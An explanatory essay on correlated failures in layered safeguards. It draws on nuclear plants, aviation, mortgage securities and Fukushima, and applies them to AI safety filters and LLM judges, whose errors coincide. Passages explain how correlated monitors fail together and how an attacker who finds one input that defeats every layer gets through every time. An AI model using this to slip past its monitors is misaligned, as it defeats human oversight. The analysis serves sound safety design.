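The nuclear databases usually give the result as alpha factors. The factor $\alpha_k$ is the share of failure events in which exactly $k$ components of a group fail. Suppose a pair of pumps has 100 recorded failure events across many plants, and both pumps failed in 5 of those events. Then $\alpha_2$ is 0.05. The beta factor is instead the share of individual pump failures that happened together. There were 95 + 10 = 105 pump failures, and 10 of them happened together, so β is 0.095. Confusing the two factors therefore causes an error of almost a factor of two.

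The real uncertainty is also large. A single plant has so few double failures that analysts must pool data from plants with different pumps, climates and maintenance. Many events are also partial. If one pump fails and inspectors find the same wear in a second pump that still runs, someone has to judge how much of a joint failure this is. The records also concern components of one type doing the same job, so they are good evidence about two similar pumps but much weaker evidence about a pump and an operator, or about two filters on an AI system.

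### How often language models err alike

Language models are easy to test together because thousands of them have answered the same public sets of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on two leaderboards. One had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the other had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, the researchers counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

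On the first leaderboard, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, architecture.

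This measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a designer of safeguards also needs to know how often both are wrong. If two filters can only allow or block a message, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, so the measure is 100% however rarely they fail together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models by how much they agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The measure therefore subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

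$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 for models that always agree. It uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, but the evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and doesn't identify a cause.

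#### Whether better models fail together more

A 2026 follow-up is closer to the use of models as safeguards. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better, and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. They convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an effective number of independent judges:

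$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

By this formula, ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The table shows the results for several groups of judges on the same 400 pairs of responses. "Open" models are small models with public weights, and "frontier" models are among the most capable on the market.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
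|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All frontier | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok models come from three companies, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Across the frontier models, pairs from different providers were about as correlated as pairs from the same provider. Question difficulty does not obviously explain this. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by the open models' errors, the correlation among frontier models was still 0.47. The correlations among jailbreak defences, by contrast, almost vanished after a similar adjustment. The open models' errors may be a poor measure of which questions are hard for stronger models.

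Stronger models can be the better choice even when their errors are more correlated, because what matters is how often both judges are wrong. By the two-layer formula, two open judges at these averages would both be wrong about 16% of the time, and two of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges about 5% of the time. The multiplication rule, which assumes independent errors, would give 0.6% for the stronger pair. The mixed group has the most independent evidence in the table, but its majority is less accurate than that of the three strong models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did best.

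The trend also has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measures how far models' answers deviate from what they should be. It reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the two models that deviated least, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.90 between the weaker models. The comparison is based on 62 tasks and on the size of the deviations, so it is thin evidence, but it shows that two strong models needn't share their weaknesses on every kind of task.

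Correlations between models' errors are mostly high on questions with numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, while human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. For rough estimates of unknown quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between pairs of small models, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Pairs from the same model family were no more correlated than other pairs.

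The same work shows how a test can miss the dependence. When several copies of one model answered the same question, they all shared the error in the model's average answer. Their deviations from that average were almost uncorrelated, so an analyst who looked only at the deviations would wrongly conclude that the copies err independently.

#### What voting recovers

Asking several models helps less when their failures are highly correlated. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that percentage fell below 30%.

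Voting can even be less accurate than relying on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the wrong models agreed on the same wrong option 87% of the time and outvoted the correct ones. A set of safeguards in which any one layer can stop the harm would have done much better than a vote, but it would also have produced every layer's false alarms.

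The most important measure for such a set is how often all its layers fail together, which correlations between pairs don't determine. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this rate directly for 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. The measured rate is based on only 17 of 330 problems, and the 95% range for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%.

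A wrong answer in the key would produce the same pattern, since it makes every model that answers correctly look mistaken. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* audited its own items and flagged 5.5% as possible errors in the key. Removing those items changed little, because the models' shared errors were large and widespread. A few wrong keys would matter for a rate as small as Chen's, so anyone measuring joint failure has to inspect each case.

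### A person and a model as two checks

Some safety proposals include no measurement of how often layers fail together. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI system can make a laboratory safer even if it misses many hazards, because people also miss hazards but for different reasons. A researcher may get tired or stop noticing a familiar danger, which doesn't happen to a model. In the main example, the researcher spots 80% of hazards and the model 70%, and a table gives the chance that both miss a hazard as 6%. That figure is 0.2 × 0.3, which is correct only if the researcher's misses and the model's are independent.

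The text calls for benchmarks that measure how far the two kinds of error are correlated, and warns that people may defer to a model that is wrong. Without that measurement, the two accuracies are consistent with any joint miss rate from zero to 20%. With a correlation of 0.3, the rate would be 11.5%, nearly twice the printed figure. A second check still helps at 11.5%, so the general argument holds. But at 20% the model adds nothing, and someone who trusts it and looks less carefully may do worse than they would without it.

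### Mortgage securities before 2008

Financiers made a similar error with far more money at stake. In a securitisation, a bank pools many loans and sells the right to their repayments in ranked classes called tranches. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only when the junior one is exhausted. The junior tranche therefore protects senior holders much as safety layers protect a plant, and the threat to senior holders is that many borrowers default together.

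Coval, Jurek and Stafford explained in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) why the safest tranches depended so heavily on estimates of correlation. They used an example with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior tranche loses if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche only if both do. The formula for two layers gives these chances of a loss:

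| Correlation between defaults | Junior tranche | Senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the analyst assumes a correlation of zero when it is actually 0.1, the junior tranche is slightly safer than expected, but the senior tranche is almost twice as risky. The expected loss on the whole pool is the same either way, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from a record of average defaults, however long and accurate.

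Real senior tranches had many more loans beneath them and were supposed to fail far less often, which made the relative error larger. Bankers then pooled tranches from different deals and divided the new pools in the same way, so an error in the first calculation carried into the second. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in different cities defaulted for the same reason, and securities with the highest ratings lost money. Chen draws a parallel with language models, saying that formulas fitted to ordinary correlations also underprice the rare event in which nearly everything in the pool fails.

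### How many joint trials a claim needs

The direct remedy is to run all the layers together on the same cases and count how often every one fails. Suppose that the true chance of joint failure is $p$. The chance of seeing no joint failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. An analyst who has seen no joint failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that

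$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a claim that layers fail together at most once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. If any joint failures occur, supporting the claim takes more trials.

| Joint failures seen in n trials | 95% upper bound on p | Trials needed for one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 times. Showing that they fail together no more often than that takes a hundred times as many trials as showing that one layer fails no more than 1% of the time. Testing costs less if one layer is cheap to run, because the tester can send 30,000 cases through it and pass on only the 300 or so that it misses. If the more expensive layer, perhaps a human reviewer, stops all of those, the joint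 claim has about as much support as if every case had gone through both layers.

Such savings in testing are not enough for the most ambitious reliability claims. Knight and Leveson report that American aviation practice allows a critical system to fail at most once in a billion hours. Confirming that rate would take three billion hours of testing, which is out of the question. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such levels of reliability, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace experiments.

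The rule also requires the trials to be independent, and test sets for AI systems often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 300 attacks and makes 100 paraphrases of each. If the outcomes for paraphrases of the same attack correlate at 0.5, the formula for the effective number of judges gives about two independent trials per group of 100. The 30,000 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 600 independent trials, and the bound is one in 200 instead of one in 10,000.

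### Attackers and changed conditions

A bound of 3/n applies to the mix of cases in the test. If one in 100,000 ordinary requests contains an input that defeats every layer, a test of 30,000 ordinary requests has a 74% chance of missing it. The resulting bound of one failure in 10,000 would be correct for ordinary use, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time and defeat the layers every time. More random trials don't solve this, because the attacker searches for failures instead of sampling requests at random. Testers can search too, by paying skilled people to break the whole set of layers, but a failed search shows only that those people didn't succeed with the time and tools they had.

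Conditions can also change without anyone intending harm. In Radpour's example, a researcher working a night shift spots only half of the hazards, which raises the joint miss rate from 6% to 15% even if the researcher and the model miss hazards independently. A daytime test would not reveal this increase. The mortgage models had the same problem on a larger scale, because a history without a national fall in house prices contains little evidence about how borrowers default during one.

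The layers in AI safeguards also change over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that a developer must measure the correlation between layer failures again whenever a model is updated. It also holds that buying models from different vendors is weak evidence of independence, since vendors train on overlapping data and often build on common models. Past trials are little evidence about a new version unless the developer can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. A developer who replaces one filter every month and wants to keep claiming a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 new joint trials each month, with no joint failures.

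## Making layers fail for different reasons

Joint tests show how often layers fail together. To make these failures rarer, a designer has to find what the layers share, such as a power supply, a program or a maintenance crew, and give each layer its own. Each separation removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others.

### What a designer can vary

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two identical guidance computers. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, recounts how the software produced a number too large for the first computer, which shut down and passed control to the second. The second ran the same software and shut down milliseconds later.

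A designer can make layers differ in at least seven ways.

| What differs | Shared cause it removes | Cost | Causes that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principle | Conditions that defeat one way of working | Two technologies to stock and learn | A wrong idea of what both must withstand |
| Supplier | A flaw in one firm's design or production | Smaller orders, a second approval | The buyer's specification, shared subcontractors |
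| Software | A coding error | Two programs to write and maintain | The specification, and problems that most programmers find hard |
| Power source | A failed supply | More generators, batteries and cables | A flood or fire that reaches both supplies |
| Location | A local fire, flood or explosion | Space, longer cables, slower access | An earthquake or other site-wide event |
| Staff | One person's repeated mistake | More people, each with less practice | The same manual, training and manager |
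| Test schedule | Hidden faults that build up in step | More visits and interruptions | Faults that the test cannot find |

No single way of making layers differ is enough. The DC-10 airliner that crashed in July 1989 had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and with power sources of different design. When the tail engine exploded, shrapnel cut the lines of all three systems. On a Lockheed L-1011 flight, several engines failed because the same personnel had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the rings that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engine jets across wide oceans must now assign different people to each engine when both need the same maintenance job.

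A common budget survives all seven choices, because one round of cuts can weaken every layer.

Staggered testing is cheap, and its benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that hidden faults arise in each of two pumps at a constant rate λ, and that a test every T months finds and repairs them. The average chance that both pumps are out of action is then roughly

$$\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3}\ \text{(tests on the same day)} \qquad \frac{5(\lambda T)^2}{24}\ \text{(tests half an interval apart)}$$

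If λT is 0.02, each pump is out of action 1% of the time on average. If both are tested on the same day, both are out 0.0133% of the time, because they are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the next test. With staggered tests the figure is 0.0083%, below the 0.01% that the multiplication rule gives. This is a rare practical case of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller thought possible in principle.

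### Fukushima Daiichi, 11 March 2011

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling must not stop. Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, relied on the grid for cooling, then on emergency diesel generators, and then on batteries and equipment that worked without the main electricity supply. The *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2011), from the US nuclear industry's safety institute, INPO, lists twelve diesels as ready for use on the day of the accident and a thirteenth as under maintenance.

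Units 1 to 3 were running when an earthquake struck at 14:46, and they shut down automatically. The shaking cut off all power from the grid. Diesel generators started and took over within about a minute.

The first tsunami wave arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake. The highest wave reached an estimated 14 to 15 metres, while the plant was designed for 5.7 metres and the ground at units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres. By 15:41 those four units had no alternating current, which large pumps need, and eleven of the twelve diesel generators were out of action.

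According to TEPCO, the plant's operator, most of the diesels and most of the switchgear that distributed their power were in the basements of the turbine buildings. Unit 2's second diesel was on the ground floor of a different building and was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps at the shore. But the switchgear connecting it to the pumps it powered was in that building's basement, as exposed as the switchgear for the other diesels.

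The same thing happened at Fukushima Daini, a nearby TEPCO plant. The figures in TEPCO's *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators* show that the water reached only three of the twelve diesels. Six of the nine dry ones were also unusable because the water had reached other equipment they needed, such as power panels and pumps.

Batteries supply the direct current that instruments, valves and controls use. At Daiichi, units 1, 2 and 4 soon lost this too, but unit 3 kept it for a time because its battery and distribution panels were not flooded. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes how much this difference mattered.

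The three reactors that had been running also had cooling systems that used a different physical principle and, according to the American Nuclear Society, could work without alternating current. At units 2 and 3, pumps driven by the reactor's own steam supplied water until they too stopped. Unit 1 had isolation condensers, which cool the reactor's steam in a tank of water and let the condensed water flow back by gravity. They need no pump, but their valves must be open, and the valve controls ran on direct current. When that power failed, fail-safe logic closed the valves. This is the right response to a broken pipe, but here it removed essentially all of unit 1's cooling. The operators had no working instruments and at first assumed that the condensers were still running. They also tried unit 1's steam-driven pump, which would not start without direct current. The fuel in all three reactors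 was damaged.

One diesel generator at unit 6 kept running because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood. Workers finished connecting units 5 and 6 at 05:00 the next morning, and the generator then supplied both.

The outer levels of defence failed for related reasons. In its procedures for severe accidents, TEPCO considered only causes inside the plant and assumed that operators could read their instruments. The emergency centre 5 km away never had its full staff, because the earthquake had damaged the transport system. All but one of the centre's communication links were down, and its staff had to leave on 14 March because of radiation from the plant.

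Different makes of diesel generator would not have helped, because almost everything depended on one estimate of how high a wave could be. Layers designed for the same worst case can all fail when something worse happens. Physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, also underestimated a worst case. In 2008, an electrical fault in the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026) notes in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow substantially exceeded that of the worst incident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

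### When another layer adds risk

Some researchers doubt that adding layers always helps, even when the layers differ. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that serious accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems have parts that interact in ways their operators do not expect, and in tightly coupled systems a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra layers add parts, which create more interactions. Perrow thought that the space shuttle's extensive redundancy made it unpredictable even to its designers.

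Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, made the same objection to regulators who added safety devices to nuclear plants wherever they could. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #60* shows how a small addition can do harm. Maintenance workers at a reactor found air leaking from the valves of its emergency shutdown system. They replaced the old rubber rings inside and put a second ring in each valve for added assurance. The extra rings stopped the leaks but also restricted airflow when the valves were open. Because the workers had changed all the valves in the same way, they had created a common cause of failure.

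Redundant equipment also needs someone or something to detect a failure and switch to the backup. In 1989 the pilot of a twin-engine British Midland jet shut down the working engine after the other had failed, and the aircraft crashed. Adding a backup for the switching system creates the same need again, because something must then select between the two.

Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show how an extra layer can raise the total risk. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With $n$ engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

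$$1 - 0.99^n + 0.09^n$$

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine explodes, and the last gives the chance that all the engines fail without an explosion.

| Engines | Chance of loss if 10% of failures are explosions | Chance of loss if 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.41% |

The second engine is well worth having in both cases. Whether a third helps depends on how often a failing engine destroys the aircraft. Boeing has argued, using very different probabilities, that its 777 is safer with two engines because having fewer engines makes a catastrophic engine failure less likely.

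### Guards who rely on one another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could produce less security. One of the new guards might be working for the attackers and could make the whole force fail together, a common-cause failure. Guards may also shirk because each expects a colleague to deal with any trouble. And people who feel well protected may take greater risks. Downer gives the Challenger shuttle as a possible example of such overconfidence. NASA knew the seals in its booster rockets were a problem, but each seal had a backup, and no failure had ever breached both.

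In the main published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another's performance but showed that the conclusion depends on how strongly they do so. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead had each added guard lower effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions.

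| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of current value | Each loses 5% of current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considered the percentage models more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that six guards are useless. But nobody had published data on the true curve, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American plants already stage. The calculations behind all three columns also multiply the guards' chances of failure, so they do not account for the accomplice.

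More guards can also help against an accomplice. A site with enough people can require two to be present for any critical task, and one traitor among twenty guards matters less than one among five. Some guards said they would run from an attack they could not hope to repel, so a larger force might also make each guard more effective.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Only infiltration reduced security by itself as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, and overconfidence left the site more exposed to infiltrators. The result follows from an assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows, so it is little evidence of how often this happens in practice. It does suggest expanding vetting and supervision along with the guard force.

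### The record of redundant systems

Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, regard redundancy as one of the reasons these organisations succeed. Downer cites Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who came to this view in 1987 from studying aircraft carriers. On navy ships, members of the navigation team share knowledge and have workloads light enough that they can watch and help one another. Under these conditions, a colleague's presence leads to more checking rather than less. But studies of successful organisations can't show how much of their success is due to redundancy.

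Complexity can also be a reason to keep layers separate instead of having fewer. According to Risktec's *2020 Vision*, Britain's nuclear regulator requires absolute separation between the systems that control a reactor and those that protect it. ATLAS, one of the large detectors at CERN, has a safety system that can shut equipment down independently of the detector's routine controls.

Airliners depend heavily on redundancy, and Downer concedes that they generally prove about as safe as regulators predict. He attributes this to regulators' long records of earlier aircraft and their requirement that new designs closely resemble the old ones, rather than to the calculations behind the predictions. Regulators of newer technologies have no such record and must rely more on calculations that assume redundant parts fail independently, an assumption nobody can prove.

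A designer who wants two layers to be different must decide which differences matter. Two circuits might have wires of different thickness, or one might use no wires, or no electricity, but the list of possible differences has no natural end. Even a written rule may leave room for disagreement about how much difference is enough. American and European regulators had identically worded requirements for separating the redundant wiring of the Boeing 747-400, but the Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process.

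Different designs may also rely on the same assumptions about normal conditions. If all of an aircraft's engines can withstand a bird of up to 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan endangers every one of them, however else they differ. The same moisture or violent shaking may impair pressure, radar and satellite altimeters. Downer still regards using different designs as good engineering.

McGrath (2018) reports in *Redundancy vs Resilience* that redundancy in railway signalling has sometimes helped and has sometimes raised costs while reducing performance and safety margins.

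### Capable attackers and failures that are not random

Unlike a flood, an attacker looks for weak points. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable attacker can get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. However many ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs a company installs, they will not stop a government's hackers who know of unrepaired flaws. One highly secure layer would be better. OscarD adds that extra layers make it harder to think about the defences as a whole and give an attacker more places to look for weaknesses.

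Suppose each weak layer stops one attack in ten. Even if the layers fail independently, 22 of them are needed to stop more attacks than a single layer that stops nine in ten. If one technique defeats every weak layer, no number of them will stop an attacker who uses it.

A commenter on the post objected that safety engineers use several barriers because even a good one can fail, not to excuse weak ones. OscarD replied that money is limited, so a designer must choose between strengthening a few layers and adding more. They therefore disagree about how to divide the money. OscarD accepts that a weak layer may still delay attackers or raise an alarm, and that even a strong argument for a system's safety may contain an unnoticed flaw. The possibility of such a flaw is a good reason to want a second layer of a different kind, however secure the first appears.

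In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object to layered safety on other grounds. They say that Reason's Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random, and they criticise analysts who multiply the failure probabilities of components, often using the manufacturer's own figures. This is a fair criticism of how people commonly use the model, but it is less fair to Reason, who traced many of the holes in the layers to decisions by managers and designers.

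Kroll and colleagues are more persuasive in arguing that an accident can happen when no component has failed. The valves of unit 1's condenser at Fukushima closed as designed, and an analysis that counted only broken valves would have missed this. They would rather design the hazard out of a system than add controls to contain it.

### Testing whether a new layer adds protection

A designer can test a proposed layer by listing everything that could make it fail. The list should cover what the layer needs to work, such as power, cooling, cables, software and staff, as well as the assumptions in its specification and the situations in which its normal behaviour would do harm. The designer then checks which of these causes would also defeat the existing layers, because the new layer adds no protection when one of those occurs.

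Suppose a plant's basement diesels all fail together on 10 of every 10,000 demands, and each proposed addition also fails 5% of the time from causes specific to it. With invented figures for the causes, the test gives these results.

| Cause of joint failure | Per 10,000 demands | Another basement diesel | Air-cooled diesel uphill | Uphill diesel with its own fuel and crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
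| Flood | 4 | struck out | counts | counts |
| Contaminated fuel | 2 | struck out | struck out | counts |
| Maintenance error | 2 | struck out | struck out | counts |
| Separate faults at the same time | 1 | counts | counts | counts |
| Causes nobody has named | 1 | struck out | struck out | struck out |
| Joint failures that remain | | 9.05 | 5.25 | 1.45 |

The multiplication rule would give 0.5 for all three. The uphill diesel generators count as protection against floods only if floodwater also can't reach their switchgear and cables.

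The total must also include any harm the new layer causes. If the extra basement diesel also started a disastrous fire on one demand in 10,000, the total would be 10.05, and the plant would be slightly safer without it. As with joint tests, the frequencies are of little use against an attacker.

The row for unnamed causes is necessary because no list of causes is complete. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. Nobody in the industry had considered ash, and airlines had taught pilots to treat signs that all four engines had failed as an instrument fault. Without that row, the best of the three proposals would appear to leave 0.45 joint failures per 10,000 demands instead of 1.45.

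## Limiting how much any one layer may count

Because neither joint tests nor lists of shared causes cover everything, regulators and standards bodies cap the credit that an analyst may give a layer. If the lowest failure probability allowed is 0.1, the analyst has to assume that the layer fails at least one time in ten, even if tests suggest one in 1,000.

### The control system of a chemical plant

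Chemical companies use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a process has enough safeguards. The analyst starts from one initiating event, such as a valve that sticks open, and estimates how often it happens in a year. Multiplying this frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand gives the expected number of accidents per year. If that exceeds the company's target, the process needs another layer or a better one.

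A layer counts only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the initiating event and the other layers, and can be tested and inspected. An alarm and an automatic shutdown that read the same gauge count as one layer, because a stuck gauge would keep both from triggering.

The hardest case is the ordinary control system, meaning the instruments, computers and operators that keep the process at its normal temperature, pressure and level. Every plant already has one, so a company can count it as a layer without adding equipment, but its failure is often what starts an accident. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, therefore limits how reliable an analyst may assume it to be. According to the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSL, 2016), a company may not assume that its control system starts a dangerous sequence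 less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. When the company counts the control system as a layer, it must assume that the system reduces the risk by a factor of less than ten.

The engineering consultancy Kenexis also describes a limit of two uses of the control system in one scenario. Its failure can be the initiating event and it can count as one layer, or it can count as two layers if something else started the sequence. The two uses must be independent. A standby controller doesn't count as redundancy because it would usually run the same program, as the second guidance computer on Ariane 5 did.

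Suppose the gas supply valve on a pressure vessel sticks open once in ten years, and four layers could prevent the vessel from bursting.

| | As claimed | With the control system capped |
|---|---|---|
| Supply valve sticks open, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Control system fails to close a second valve | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Operator fails to respond to a separate alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
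| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per year | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

A company with a target of one accident in a million years would accept either result. If it left out the automatic shutdown to save money, the claimed figures would give 10⁻⁷ accidents a year, which still meets the target, but the capped figures would give 10⁻⁵, which does not. Under the cap, the company therefore has to build the shutdown system.

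The capped result still assumes that the layers fail independently. A shared cause that defeats all four layers on one demand in 100,000 would alone produce 10⁻⁶ accidents a year, ten times the capped figure.

Analysts can also disagree about what to count. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the Health and Safety Executive asked 15 similar sites for layer-of-protection analyses and found the results worryingly inconsistent. The Process Safety Leadership Group later included guidance on the method in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

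### The chance that the analysis is wrong

There is a more general reason to distrust a figure like one accident in a billion years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})$$

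Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the analysis of the pressure vessel contains a serious flaw, such as a missed way for the pressure to rise, and that with such a flaw the vessel would burst once in 10,000 years. The second part of the formula is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million a year. The first part is the calculated one in a billion, so reducing it further with better layers would hardly lower the total. The formula has the same form as the common-cause bound, with the flaw in the analysis in place of the shared cause.

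Experts make such mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

The argument's weakness is that it needs two numbers nobody has. The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate, and the chance of harm given a flaw is harder, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Ord and his colleagues discussed fears that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth, they argued that the chance of a mistake in the physicists' reassurances was much larger than the tiny risk those reassurances implied. That is a good reason not to take the tiny figure as the actual risk, but it does not show that the collider was dangerous.

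A cap is a crude way to allow for the second part of the formula without estimating it. It prevents an analyst from claiming a figure far lower than the chance of error.

### Claim limits for British nuclear plants

In its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says an operator should generally not claim that common-cause failures will defeat a system less often than once in 100,000 demands. That limit is for simple systems, and for complex or new ones it may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. ONR describes the one-in-100,000 figure as its own judgement of the best that current data and methods could support, and would consider a lower one in exceptional circumstances if the operator made a strong case.

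The limits for computers are stricter because software fails through design faults, which running identical copies does not remove. The table gives the lowest failure probabilities that operators may normally claim under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023).

| System | Lowest failure probability per demand |
|---|---|
| Any computer-based system without a special justification | about 0.3 |
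| Several low-integrity systems in one accident sequence, taken together | about 0.1 |
| Class 3 system, the least important class | 0.01 |
| Class 2 system | 0.001 |
| Class 1 system, the most important class | 0.0001 |

An operator who offers no special evidence therefore gets almost no credit. To get more, the operator has to show that the developers followed strict standards and that independent specialists examined the result. Statistical testing can support the case. According to ONR, supporting a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

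Without the limit on several systems together, an operator could combine many small claims for weak systems into a large one, even though the same software fault might affect them all. If the control system and the alarm in the pressure vessel example both ran on ordinary plant computers, this rule would set the pair's failure probability at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the calculated accident rate would be 10⁻⁶ a year.

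At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England, the reactor's protection had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, a far stricter target than designers could claim to meet with any single system. They therefore used two, with typical claims of one failure in 1,000 demands for the first and one in 10,000 for the second, and multiplied the figures. They justified the multiplication by building the second system from simple hardware. The Office for Nuclear Regulation considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their figures. It normally expects the second system to be simple hardware, though it may accept two different computer systems after a detailed review of the case.

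So the cap led the designers towards a different kind of layer, which is probably its most useful effect. The combined claim still depends on the layers failing independently. By the rule for failure-free trials, confirming that claim directly would take about 30 million joint tests.

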